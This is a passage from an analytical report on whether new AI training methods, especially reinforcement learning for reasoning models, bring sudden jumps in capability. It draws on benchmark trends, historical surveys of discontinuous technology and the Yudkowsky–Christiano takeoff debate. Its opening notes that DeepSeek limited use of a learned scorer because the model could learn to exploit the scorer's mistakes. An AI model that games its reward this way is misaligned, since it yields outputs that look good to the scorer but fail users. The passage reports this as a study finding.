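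For questions without a checkable answer, the second round used a separate network to score how helpful the model's replies were. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Experience-driven training worked best where a simple program could judge the result.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute has been growing. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch estimates that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining. The upper figure comes from a slide xAI showed at the launch.

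### Scores before and after

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o: 12% | o1: 74% |
| AIME 2024 | V3-Base: 15.6% | R1-Zero: 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o: about 49% | o1: 78% |

The AIME scores are averages for a single attempt at each problem, and extra attempts raised them further. OpenAI reports that o1 reached 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. R1-Zero reached 86.7% with its most common answer.

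GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. According to a news article republished by Human Progress, experts with PhDs scored just under 70% on it. In the same article, the chemist Andrew White said chatbots had improved disappointingly little at scientific tasks in the year and a half after GPT-4, but that o1 had changed this.

R1-Zero offers a clearer comparison than o1 because DeepSeek tested the same network before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is only o1's likely predecessor, and OpenAI may also have changed other things. But V3-Base had no special training in answering questions, so its score of 15.6% probably understates what imitation alone could have achieved.

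R1-Zero's scores rose over 10,400 training steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The scores and the length of the answers both rose sharply at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so at least one sudden increase came from changing a setting.

### Better training or longer answers?

Reasoning models use much more computing power per question than earlier models did, which could explain part of their lead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate this effect from that of reasoning training because it can answer with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. On that assumption, Claude 3.7's lead over Claude 3.5 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further gain from extended thinking measures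 the effect of longer answers. Epoch found that the two contributed about equally.

However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, so some of the apparent training effect is also due to length. A stricter comparison uses a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score at the number of tokens Claude 3.5 used. Only the difference between that estimate and Claude 3.5's actual score counts as the effect of training.

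| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

By this measure, most of the improvement came from longer answers, which users pay for with every question. On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens.

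Reinforcement learning still mattered, though, because it seems to have made extra computation during answering useful, much as AlphaGo's networks made its search more effective. A model without this training might gain little from writing 30 times as much, because it hasn't learned to check its work or try another approach. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training without any direct reward for length.

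### The tenfold estimate

In August 2025 Epoch estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Its researchers used data from OpenAI's GPT models to fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its pretraining compute. They then divided the compute at which the curve reached o1's score by GPT-4o's compute.

On GPQA Diamond, matching o1 through pretraining alone would have taken about 9 times as much compute as GPT-4o used. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would have been roughly 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch thinks the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates of the multiplier were mostly around 10, though they ranged from 1 to 100 for the Claude models.

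Epoch calls several aspects of its own method "quite suspicious". The estimate doesn't separate the effect of training from that of longer answers, the pairing of models is partly guesswork, and there were few data points. Some test questions may also have been in the training data. The curve ignores improvements in pretraining methods, which Epoch thinks could make the gain look smaller than it was. Epoch inferred its figure for GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, so if the August estimate used that figure, the calculation was partly circular.

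Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress, slightly more than they estimate for the transformer. But the compute used for leading models was also growing about fourfold a year. Together, the two trends increased effective compute almost twelvefold a year, so a tenfold gain equaled about eleven months of combined progress.

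### A small jump and a steeper slope

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and three other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

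In Epoch's data of September 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, scored 136.6, a jump of 6.6 points over the record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set 12 weeks earlier. Its lead over the trend depends on which prior trend is used.

| Prior trend | Points per year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Extended record, from December 2021 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
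| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The first two estimates are close to the 11 months implied by the tenfold gain in compute. The third uses only the 15 months before o1, when the index hardly moved. All three are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The change in slope had a larger effect than the initial gap. The record for reasoning models rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The two fitted lines were 4.7 points apart in September 2024. If the older line had continued unchanged, they would have been about 18 points apart by June 2026, and roughly three quarters of that difference would have come from the faster pace.

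An earlier analysis by Epoch dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate nearly doubled from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% confidence interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1-preview came out in September. But the fitted lines had to meet at the break, so the method could not represent a jump, and a jump in September may have made the estimated date earlier.

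One of the scores may also have had the wrong date. In the earlier analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 points in May 2024, but in the newer data the May version scores 127.2 and the September version 132.7. Dating the September version's score to May would make progress seem to speed up before reasoning models arrived.

*General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, raises the more basic objection that the index's units, like IQ points, depend on modelling assumptions. Ten points at the top of the scale therefore may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down, and a different scale could make the slope change look larger or smaller.

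### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models in more natural units. It times people on tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. The table compares METR's original estimates with a trend that starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate.

| Model | Release | Estimated task length (minutes) | Trend (minutes) |
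|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 25 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 35 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 81 |

Time horizons did not jump when reasoning models arrived. The first one, o1-preview, was slightly below trend, and a month later a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reasoning training, overtook it with a time horizon of 30 minutes. Later reasoning models moved ahead of the trend, as they would after a slope change. These estimates are rough, and the interval for o1-preview is 12 to 41 minutes.

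METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the full series since 2019. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same recent period, so part of the difference came from the new tasks. The revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

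These figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, though the task lengths themselves could be off by more than a factor of two.

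Some researchers had expected reinforcement learning to have a larger effect. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for task lengths of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt found that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but had no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

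Others go further and argue that reasoning models arrived gradually, although they were the largest publicly known breakthrough of their time. On this view, the first version of a new idea usually improves only a little on existing methods, and better versions follow. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. METR's estimates fit this view well. The mathematics scores fit it less well, but gradual progress can look sudden when a company works on a method privately for months before releasing a model.

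### Did reinforcement learning cause the faster pace?

R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's mathematics. It is harder to show that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress across many benchmarks because, as Epoch points out, developers made several changes within the same few months. They trained models with more reinforcement learning, let them write out their reasoning, and used more computing power for each answer.

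Non-reasoning models also improved faster. Their top score on the capability index rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Larger pretraining runs probably explain part of this, since GPT-4.5 likely used more compute than its predecessors. Reinforcement learning may also have helped indirectly. According to Epoch, DeepSeek-V3, which counts as a non-reasoning model, learned partly from the output of an early version of R1.

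The pattern of gains across subjects is better evidence for reinforcement learning. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has concentrated on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

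In its 2025 analysis, Epoch found almost no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. Reasoning models barely improved on the earlier trend in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. But they did better on some other open-ended and visual tests, so the ease of checking answers doesn't fully explain these differences.

METR tested more open-ended work in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker at those requiring judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues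 that benchmarks overstate progress on real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The faster pace may not last if it depends on the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every few months only while it was a small part of total training compute, according to a 2025 Epoch analysis reported by The Decoder. Epoch expected reasoning compute to catch up with the total as early as 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year. The capability index did not yet show a slowdown in mid-2026, when it was still rising at about 14 points a year.

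Some evidence also suggests a second acceleration with a different cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, summarises METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with AI research. If that is right, progress can speed up without another change of paradigm.

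Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because METR's published report leaves out parts of the analysis. According to Globaia, a website that covers the report, METR used Anthropic's own version of the capability index and included unreleased models.

### A leap on a new benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores can rise without an obvious change of method. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test in March 2026. It places a program in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

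The benchmark had no earlier results, so the years-ahead formula does not apply. The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. This 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September.

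All three models were reasoning models, so the rise did not follow a switch from imitation to experience. It also did not coincide with a jump in general ability between the first two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. Epoch's capability index rose by 6.6 points between them in five and a half months, almost exactly the usual rate of 14 points a year.

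## From surveys of sudden progress to a base rate

To forecast what the next change of method will bring, we need to know how often jumps happen as well as how large past ones were. The biggest collection of cases covers technology in general. Between about 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, looked for sudden advances in technologies ranging from pyramids to particle accelerators.

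### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for something measurable, such as how many pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. They left out many suggestions because they couldn't find data, and about fifty were still unexamined or unfinished when they described their methods.

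The researchers then estimated how fast each record had been rising before each new advance. They usually assumed a straight line or an exponential, leaned towards the exponential when the shape was unclear, and didn't search for curves that fitted better. They calculated the rate as the average progress between an early record and the latest one. After a single sudden advance they kept using the old rate, but after two in a row they started a new, faster trend. They did not measure a jump if there were fewer than two earlier records.

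The George Washington Bridge in New York is a good example. The longest bridge span was 577 feet in 1826 and 1,850 feet in 1929, so the record had grown by about 12.4 feet a year. In 1931 the new bridge raised it to 3,501 feet. The extra 1,651 feet equal about 134 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed puts the bridge about 132 years ahead of the trend.

That makes the bridge a large jump, since it passes the higher of AI Impacts' two thresholds, 10 and 100 years. But this assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line. An exponential trend through the same two records puts the bridge only about 54 years ahead, even though it is one of the clearest cases in the survey.

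The researchers judged that many of the jumps were not clear breaks from the earlier trend, because the earlier records were too few or too irregular to extrapolate from. AI Impacts calls the clear breaks "robust".

### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and 20 of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.

| | All jumps over 10 years | All jumps over 100 years | Clear jumps over 10 years | Clear jumps over 100 years |
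|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

One event can cause several jumps. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic broke the speed records for both passengers and military cargo. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and only ten events caused a clear jump of more than a hundred years.

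*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes those ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun from the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987.

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Sixteen years of improvement therefore showed up in the transatlantic speed record all at once, as a jump equal to 351 years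 of progress at the earlier rate. Convolutional networks similarly improved for years on smaller pictures before they were applied to ImageNet.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow, as it did after AlexNet.

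Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. One was image recognition, for which AI Impacts had data from only two earlier contests. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out to Grace.

Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends about product features, such as ship size, but in only two of the six that roughly measured how well a product did its job. A machine-learning benchmark seems closer to the second kind, since researchers compete directly to improve it. Six trends are too few to say much, but they suggest that the overall figure of 53% is too high for benchmarks.

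### Why 53% is not the base rate

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share with jumps is weak evidence of how common jumps are in technology as a whole. Suppose there were 1,000 trends and only 20 had jumped. If people remembered all 20 and suggested 18 others, 53% of the trends in the survey would have jumps, compared with 2% of all 1,000.

AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Its researchers wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to occur. They didn't try to estimate a frequency for a well-defined class. They also examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which would bias the figures downward.

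AI Impacts formed its view of the base rate partly before it finished the survey. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers whether progress will jump around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It calls the base rate for all technologies "extremely low". By then, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress.

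By April 2020 Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but the team later found many jumps where it wasn't looking for them. The 2018 page kept its stronger wording in a May 2020 update.

The low default rate also doesn't count the first time something appears. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common but uninteresting, and expects an important new ability to show up in some broader measure that people were already tracking. That assumption is reasonable for most products but harder to apply to language models, which have acquired abilities that nobody was measuring beforehand.

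Another way to reduce the selection problem is to start from a list that someone made for a different purpose. A forecaster went through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had advanced in a big jump. The forecaster based these judgements mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, and guessed that only about four of the 12, or 8% of the full list, would pass AI Impacts' test for a clear jump of over a century's progress.

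Both percentages describe a technology's entire history. The chance of a jump at a particular moment must be lower, unless jumps are especially likely at that moment. AI Impacts found that only 1.4% of new records were clear jumps of more than a hundred years of progress. A change of method is more likely to produce a jump than an average new record is, so its rate should be higher than 1.4%, but we can't tell how much higher from a survey of ships and bridges.

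### The machine-learning episodes compared

The machine-learning episodes fit the question better because each started with a change of method. An empty cell in the table means there is no usable estimate.

| Episode | Years ahead of trend | Compute-equivalent gain | Length of prior record | Jump or slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in speech, 2009–2012 | About 0 | | 9 years | Probably slope change |
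| AlexNet, 2012 | 3–6 | | 2 contests, a year apart | Both |
| DQN, 2013 | | | 17 months | |
| AlphaGo, 2015–2016 | From 1 year late to 12 years early | | 4 years or more | Probably jump |
| Statistical contact prediction, 2016 | About 4 | | Many years | Jump |
| Transformer, 2017 | Under 0.5 for most translation records | 7–29, or up to 352 by extrapolation | About a year | Small jump, possible slope change |
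| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | About 0 | | 14 months | Neither |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 1.6 | | 4 years | Both |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 2–5 | | 2–4 years | Jump |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 0.6–2 | About 10 | 1–3 years | Small jump and slope change |

Most of the third column is empty because nobody scaled up the old methods to see how much compute they would have needed. Only the transformer and the reasoning models have such published estimates. Even a large gain wouldn't prove that there was a new paradigm. OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute, though both learned by self-play. A retrained version of OpenAI's Dota 2 program surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the compute.

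The short records also affect how large a jump the formula can register. In 2011, the year before AlexNet, the winning ImageNet error was 25.8%, down 2.4 points from 2010. At that rate it would have reached zero in another 10.75 years. A program that made no mistakes in 2012 would therefore have been 9.75 years ahead of trend on the raw error, just short of AI Impacts' threshold.

Protein prediction has a similar ceiling. The average score on the hardest targets was 52.9 in 2016, after rising by about 3.6 points a year. Even if AlphaFold 2 had scored a perfect 100 four years later, it would have been only about nine years ahead of that trend. The ten-year threshold suits records that rise slowly over centuries, but it can be impossible to meet on a benchmark that improves quickly and has a maximum score. The logarithm and the reciprocal of the error have no such ceiling, which is another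 reason to prefer them for image recognition.

So the absence of ten-year jumps in the table is weaker evidence for gradual progress than it seems. A lower threshold, such as two years, is more informative because AI now improves so quickly that an unexpected jump equal to two years of progress could outpace the safety tests and regulations designed for existing models.

### Laplace's rule

With so few cases, simply dividing the number of jumps by the number of switches gives silly answers. If none of three switches produced a jump, the result would be 0%, which would mean a jump was impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. After s jumps in n switches, it puts the chance of a jump at the next switch at

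(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that jumps occur in an unknown share p of switches, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s jumps in n switches, the weight on each possible value is proportional to

p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s).

The weighted average of p is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the rule adds two imaginary cases to the real ones, one with a jump and one without.

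*A toy model for technological existential risk* applies the same rule to a much worse event, comparing new technologies to balls drawn from an urn in which a black ball stands for catastrophe. No black ball has come up, so s is 0. Choosing n is harder, because nobody knows how much time or research should count as one draw. For machine learning, s is also hard to choose, because it depends on how large an advance has to be to count as a jump.

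AI Impacts' estimates put AlexNet short of a ten-year jump, and most estimates put the transformer far below one. DQN has no reliable estimate, so counting it as a case without a jump favors the view that progress was gradual. With no jumps in three cases, the rule of succession gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%, that the next case will be a ten-year jump.

AlexNet counts as a two-year jump on every estimate. The transformer might, because its gain in compute is worth about two years of algorithmic progress on Ho and colleagues' estimate and more on Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. DQN might too, although a rough comparison with later progress put it at two years at most. The rule gives 2/5, or 40%, if one of the three cases counts, and 3/5, or 60%, if two do.

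These percentages are very uncertain. With no jumps in three cases, the probability that p is greater than x is (1 − x)^4. This gives a 5% chance that p is above 53% and a 5% chance that it is below 1.3%, so although the average is 20%, jumps could occur at about half of all switches or at almost none.

Small changes in the counting also matter. The ten-year estimate rises from 20% to 25% if DQN is left out because nobody can measure it. It rises to 40% if AlexNet is instead counted as a ten-year jump, as one of its higher estimates would allow.

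Much of the 20% comes from the rule's starting point. Before any cases, the rule gives 50%, and three switches without a jump lower it to 20%. Someone who thinks jumps are rare across technology would start lower. Starting from the 24% found in the Wikipedia list, with the same weight of two imaginary cases, gives (0.48 + 0)/(2 + 3), or about 10%. Starting from the stricter 8% gives about 3%. Three cases are too few to settle which starting point is right.

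### Adding the less famous cases and the failures

The ten switches in the comparison table are a broader sample than the three famous ones. Adding seven ideas that failed to replace the standard method broadens it further: early neural networks for speech, layer-by-layer pretraining, physics-based refinement of protein models, early end-to-end folding, capsule networks, evolution strategies, and state-space models such as Mamba.

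Three of the ten successes were probably at least two years ahead: AlexNet, statistical contact prediction and AlphaFold 2. The higher count in the table below adds AlphaGo and either DQN or the transformer. It leaves out the reasoning models, which were two years ahead only when compared with the slowest of the earlier trends.

| Reference class | Cases | Ten-year jumps | Chance at the next switch | Two-year jumps | Chance at the next switch |
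|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three famous switches | 3 | 0 | 20% | 1–2 | 40–60% |
| All ten switches in the comparison | 10 | 0 | 8% | 3–5 | 33–50% |
| The ten switches and seven failures | 17 | 0 | 5% | 3–5 | 21–32% |

The wider samples lower the estimates for both two-year and ten-year jumps, but the two-year estimate falls much less. Even with the failures included, about one in four new methods produced a jump of two years or more. The ten-year estimates depend on excluding the most extreme calculations. If AlexNet and AlphaGo both count as ten-year jumps, the estimate for the ten switches rises from 8% to 25%.

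The seventeen cases are also not fully independent, so they contain less information than seventeen separate experiments would. Deep speech networks were a later, better version of the neural networks that had failed around 1990. AlphaFold 2 built on AlphaFold and on the end-to-end folding programs. Five of the ten successes came from DeepMind, which had more computing power and larger teams than most of its rivals, so the jumps in those five cases may partly reflect a rich laboratory entering a small field.

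### Converting compute into years

A compute-equivalent gain can also tell us whether a new method was two years ahead, provided we know how much effective compute the field normally adds in that time. One recent forecast puts two years of overall AI progress at perhaps 400 times as much effective compute. The conversion is then

months ahead = 24 × log(gain) / log(400).

A tenfold gain, such as the one Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models, equals 24 months × 1/2.6, or about nine months. By this measure, a gain would have to be at least 400-fold to pass the two-year threshold.

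The 400-fold figure is in line with current growth rates. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes estimates that better algorithms add another three- to fourfold a year, though it warns that these estimates measure different things. With the higher estimate, the combined growth is twentyfold in one year, or 400-fold in two.

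We can't use the same rate for 2012 or 2017, because it describes leading language models in a period when companies were rapidly increasing what they spent on training. If effective compute in an earlier field grew only fourfold a year, a tenfold gain would have put it about 20 months ahead of trend instead of nine. Using the faster rate could therefore make the transformer look less sudden than it was for researchers in 2017.

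An exchange rate between compute and years of progress only makes sense in a field where extra compute already improves results, so it may not apply to AlexNet at all. Progress in image recognition before 2012 came mostly from people designing better features, and the old programs gained little from extra compute. Four hundred times as much compute would probably not have given a 2011 program anything like two years of progress.

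### Which past cases should count

The right reference class depends on what we want to predict. Successful switches are the right class for predicting what will happen if experience-driven training replaces imitation, because this report counts an idea as a paradigm switch only if it replaced the old method. The failures matter for the earlier question of whether a method that some researchers now promote will turn out to be a jump.

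We can keep those two questions apart by writing

chance of a jump = chance that the method takes over × chance of a jump if it does.

If experience-driven training has a 50% chance of becoming the dominant method, and a successful switch has an estimated 33–50% chance of bringing a two-year jump, then the chance of both is 17–25%. The 50% figure is only an illustration, because the list of seven failures is too incomplete to support a real estimate.

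Neither factor indicates when the switch will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a rough estimate using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, which suggests nine more years before anything equally revolutionary. In the usual mathematical form of the rule, the chance of a replacement within the next x years is x/(9 + x), or 25% for three years. If a switch brings a two-year jump 40% of the time, the chance of a switch with such a jump in the next three years is about 10%. Reasoning models complicate this estimate because they may already be the start of the next paradigm.

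The most relevant reference class would contain only switches from imitating humans to learning from experience, but it has hardly any members. It excludes AlexNet, Deep Q-Networks and Transformers, because none of them replaced human examples with experience. That leaves AlphaGo Zero, which stopped using human games altogether, and the reasoning models, which still get most of their training from human text.

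Neither case was ten years ahead of trend, so Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of a ten-year jump. The estimate for a two-year jump is 25% or 50%, depending on which earlier trend we compare the reasoning models with. AlphaStar could be a third case, because DeepMind tried training it without human games and got a much weaker program. Counting that as a change of method without a jump lowers the ten-year estimate to 20%, the same as for the three famous cases.

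That agreement means very little. If we count only complete switches, we have one case, AlphaGo Zero, and the estimate is 33%. Most of that figure comes from the two imaginary cases the rule adds.

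## Whether the past cases predict the next switch

A base rate is useful only if the next switch resembles the earlier ones. Some researchers think it will, because technologies that attract a lot of money usually improve in small steps. Others think a switch to learning from experience could differ so much from the arrival of AlexNet or the transformer that the old cases are a poor guide.

### Do well-funded fields avoid jumps?

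The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) debated this question in an online chat. Christiano argued that progress would be gradual, because things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. He argued that when many well-funded teams compete for a record, they have already found the easy gains. One trick can make an individual project start working, but it rarely improves the best result by much.

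Christiano also expected companies to invest enormous sums in AI, perhaps trillions of dollars, before anyone built a system that could transform the world. If both claims are right, that system will have predecessors that can do much the same things slightly less well. He said his forecast would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from a historical total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

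Christiano also argued that AlphaGo could improve so much on earlier Go programs because there had been so little investment in them. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, one of the best earlier programs, and then DeepMind put a large laboratory to work on the problem. Even so, he estimated the jump at only a few years of progress. He repeated the argument about investment in a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky.

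A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible illustrates what he means. Participants cut the training time 15-fold using 21 separate innovations. If all 21 contributed equally, each made training only about 14% faster.

The earlier switches fit Christiano's claim fairly well. Large companies were already working on speech recognition and translation, and the new methods brought little or no jump in the best scores. AlexNet and DQN became known for their results on new benchmarks that few teams had worked on. Protein prediction fits less well, because dozens of experienced groups were working on it, yet AlphaFold 2 was two to five years ahead of trend. Christiano could answer that those groups were small compared with DeepMind, but that doesn't explain the four-year gain in contact prediction in 2016, which came before DeepMind entered the field.

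### Precursors that hardly matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that powerful inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but none of them flew 80% as well. His other main example is the nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor k is the average number that go on to split further atoms. After n rounds, a starting number N₀ becomes

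N = N₀ · kⁿ.

Suppose two almost identical designs each start with 1,000 neutrons. After 10,000 rounds, the chain reaction with k = 0.999 has dwindled to less than one neutron on average, while the one with k = 1.001 has grown to about 22 million.

Ordinary work can have thresholds too. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it, and checking an AI system's attempt costs $30. If the system is right 90% of the time and a person redoes the failures, the average cost is $40. At 99% it is $31. Once the system is reliable enough for people to stop checking, the cost falls almost to zero. Demand for human labour would then drop suddenly, even if the system's accuracy had risen smoothly.

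Yudkowsky also doubted that the money would fund the right approach. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with comparable hardware was building a program like it. He thinks major inventions often start as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field, because the people funding the field don't know which approach will succeed. He calls such undiscovered opportunities "secrets", a term he takes from the investor Peter Thiel.

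That objection is weaker for experience-driven training in general than it was for Go. Silver and Sutton have both founded companies to pursue it, and the leading laboratories already use reinforcement learning. The broad direction is widely known, although the particular design that makes it work could still be secret.

### Chimpanzees, humans and transformers

Yudkowsky also argued that fairly small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain produced one that could eventually build spacecraft, so a small change in an AI design might bring a similar leap. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI developers would look for them.

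*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it thinks of hiring a sales department. Alexander found Christiano's reply convincing enough to put little weight on the chimpanzee example. But developers can also overlook abilities they aren't aiming for. Language models they trained to predict text turned out to also write programs and answer questions.

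Yudkowsky asked whether adding transformers to graphs of model performance would produce an interesting jump, and Christiano said it would not. Christiano thought transformers helped significantly, but not by much compared with larger models or other design improvements, though he admitted he had only one good graph in mind. Later experiments have shown that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that a decisive method might first do well on tasks few people were measuring.

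Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the debate, a slow takeoff meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A fast takeoff would come without the warning of that earlier four-year doubling. It would be a much larger event than a two-year jump on a benchmark, so the one-in-three figure isn't an estimate of how often new methods bring jumps.

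### The brain as a different kind of precedent

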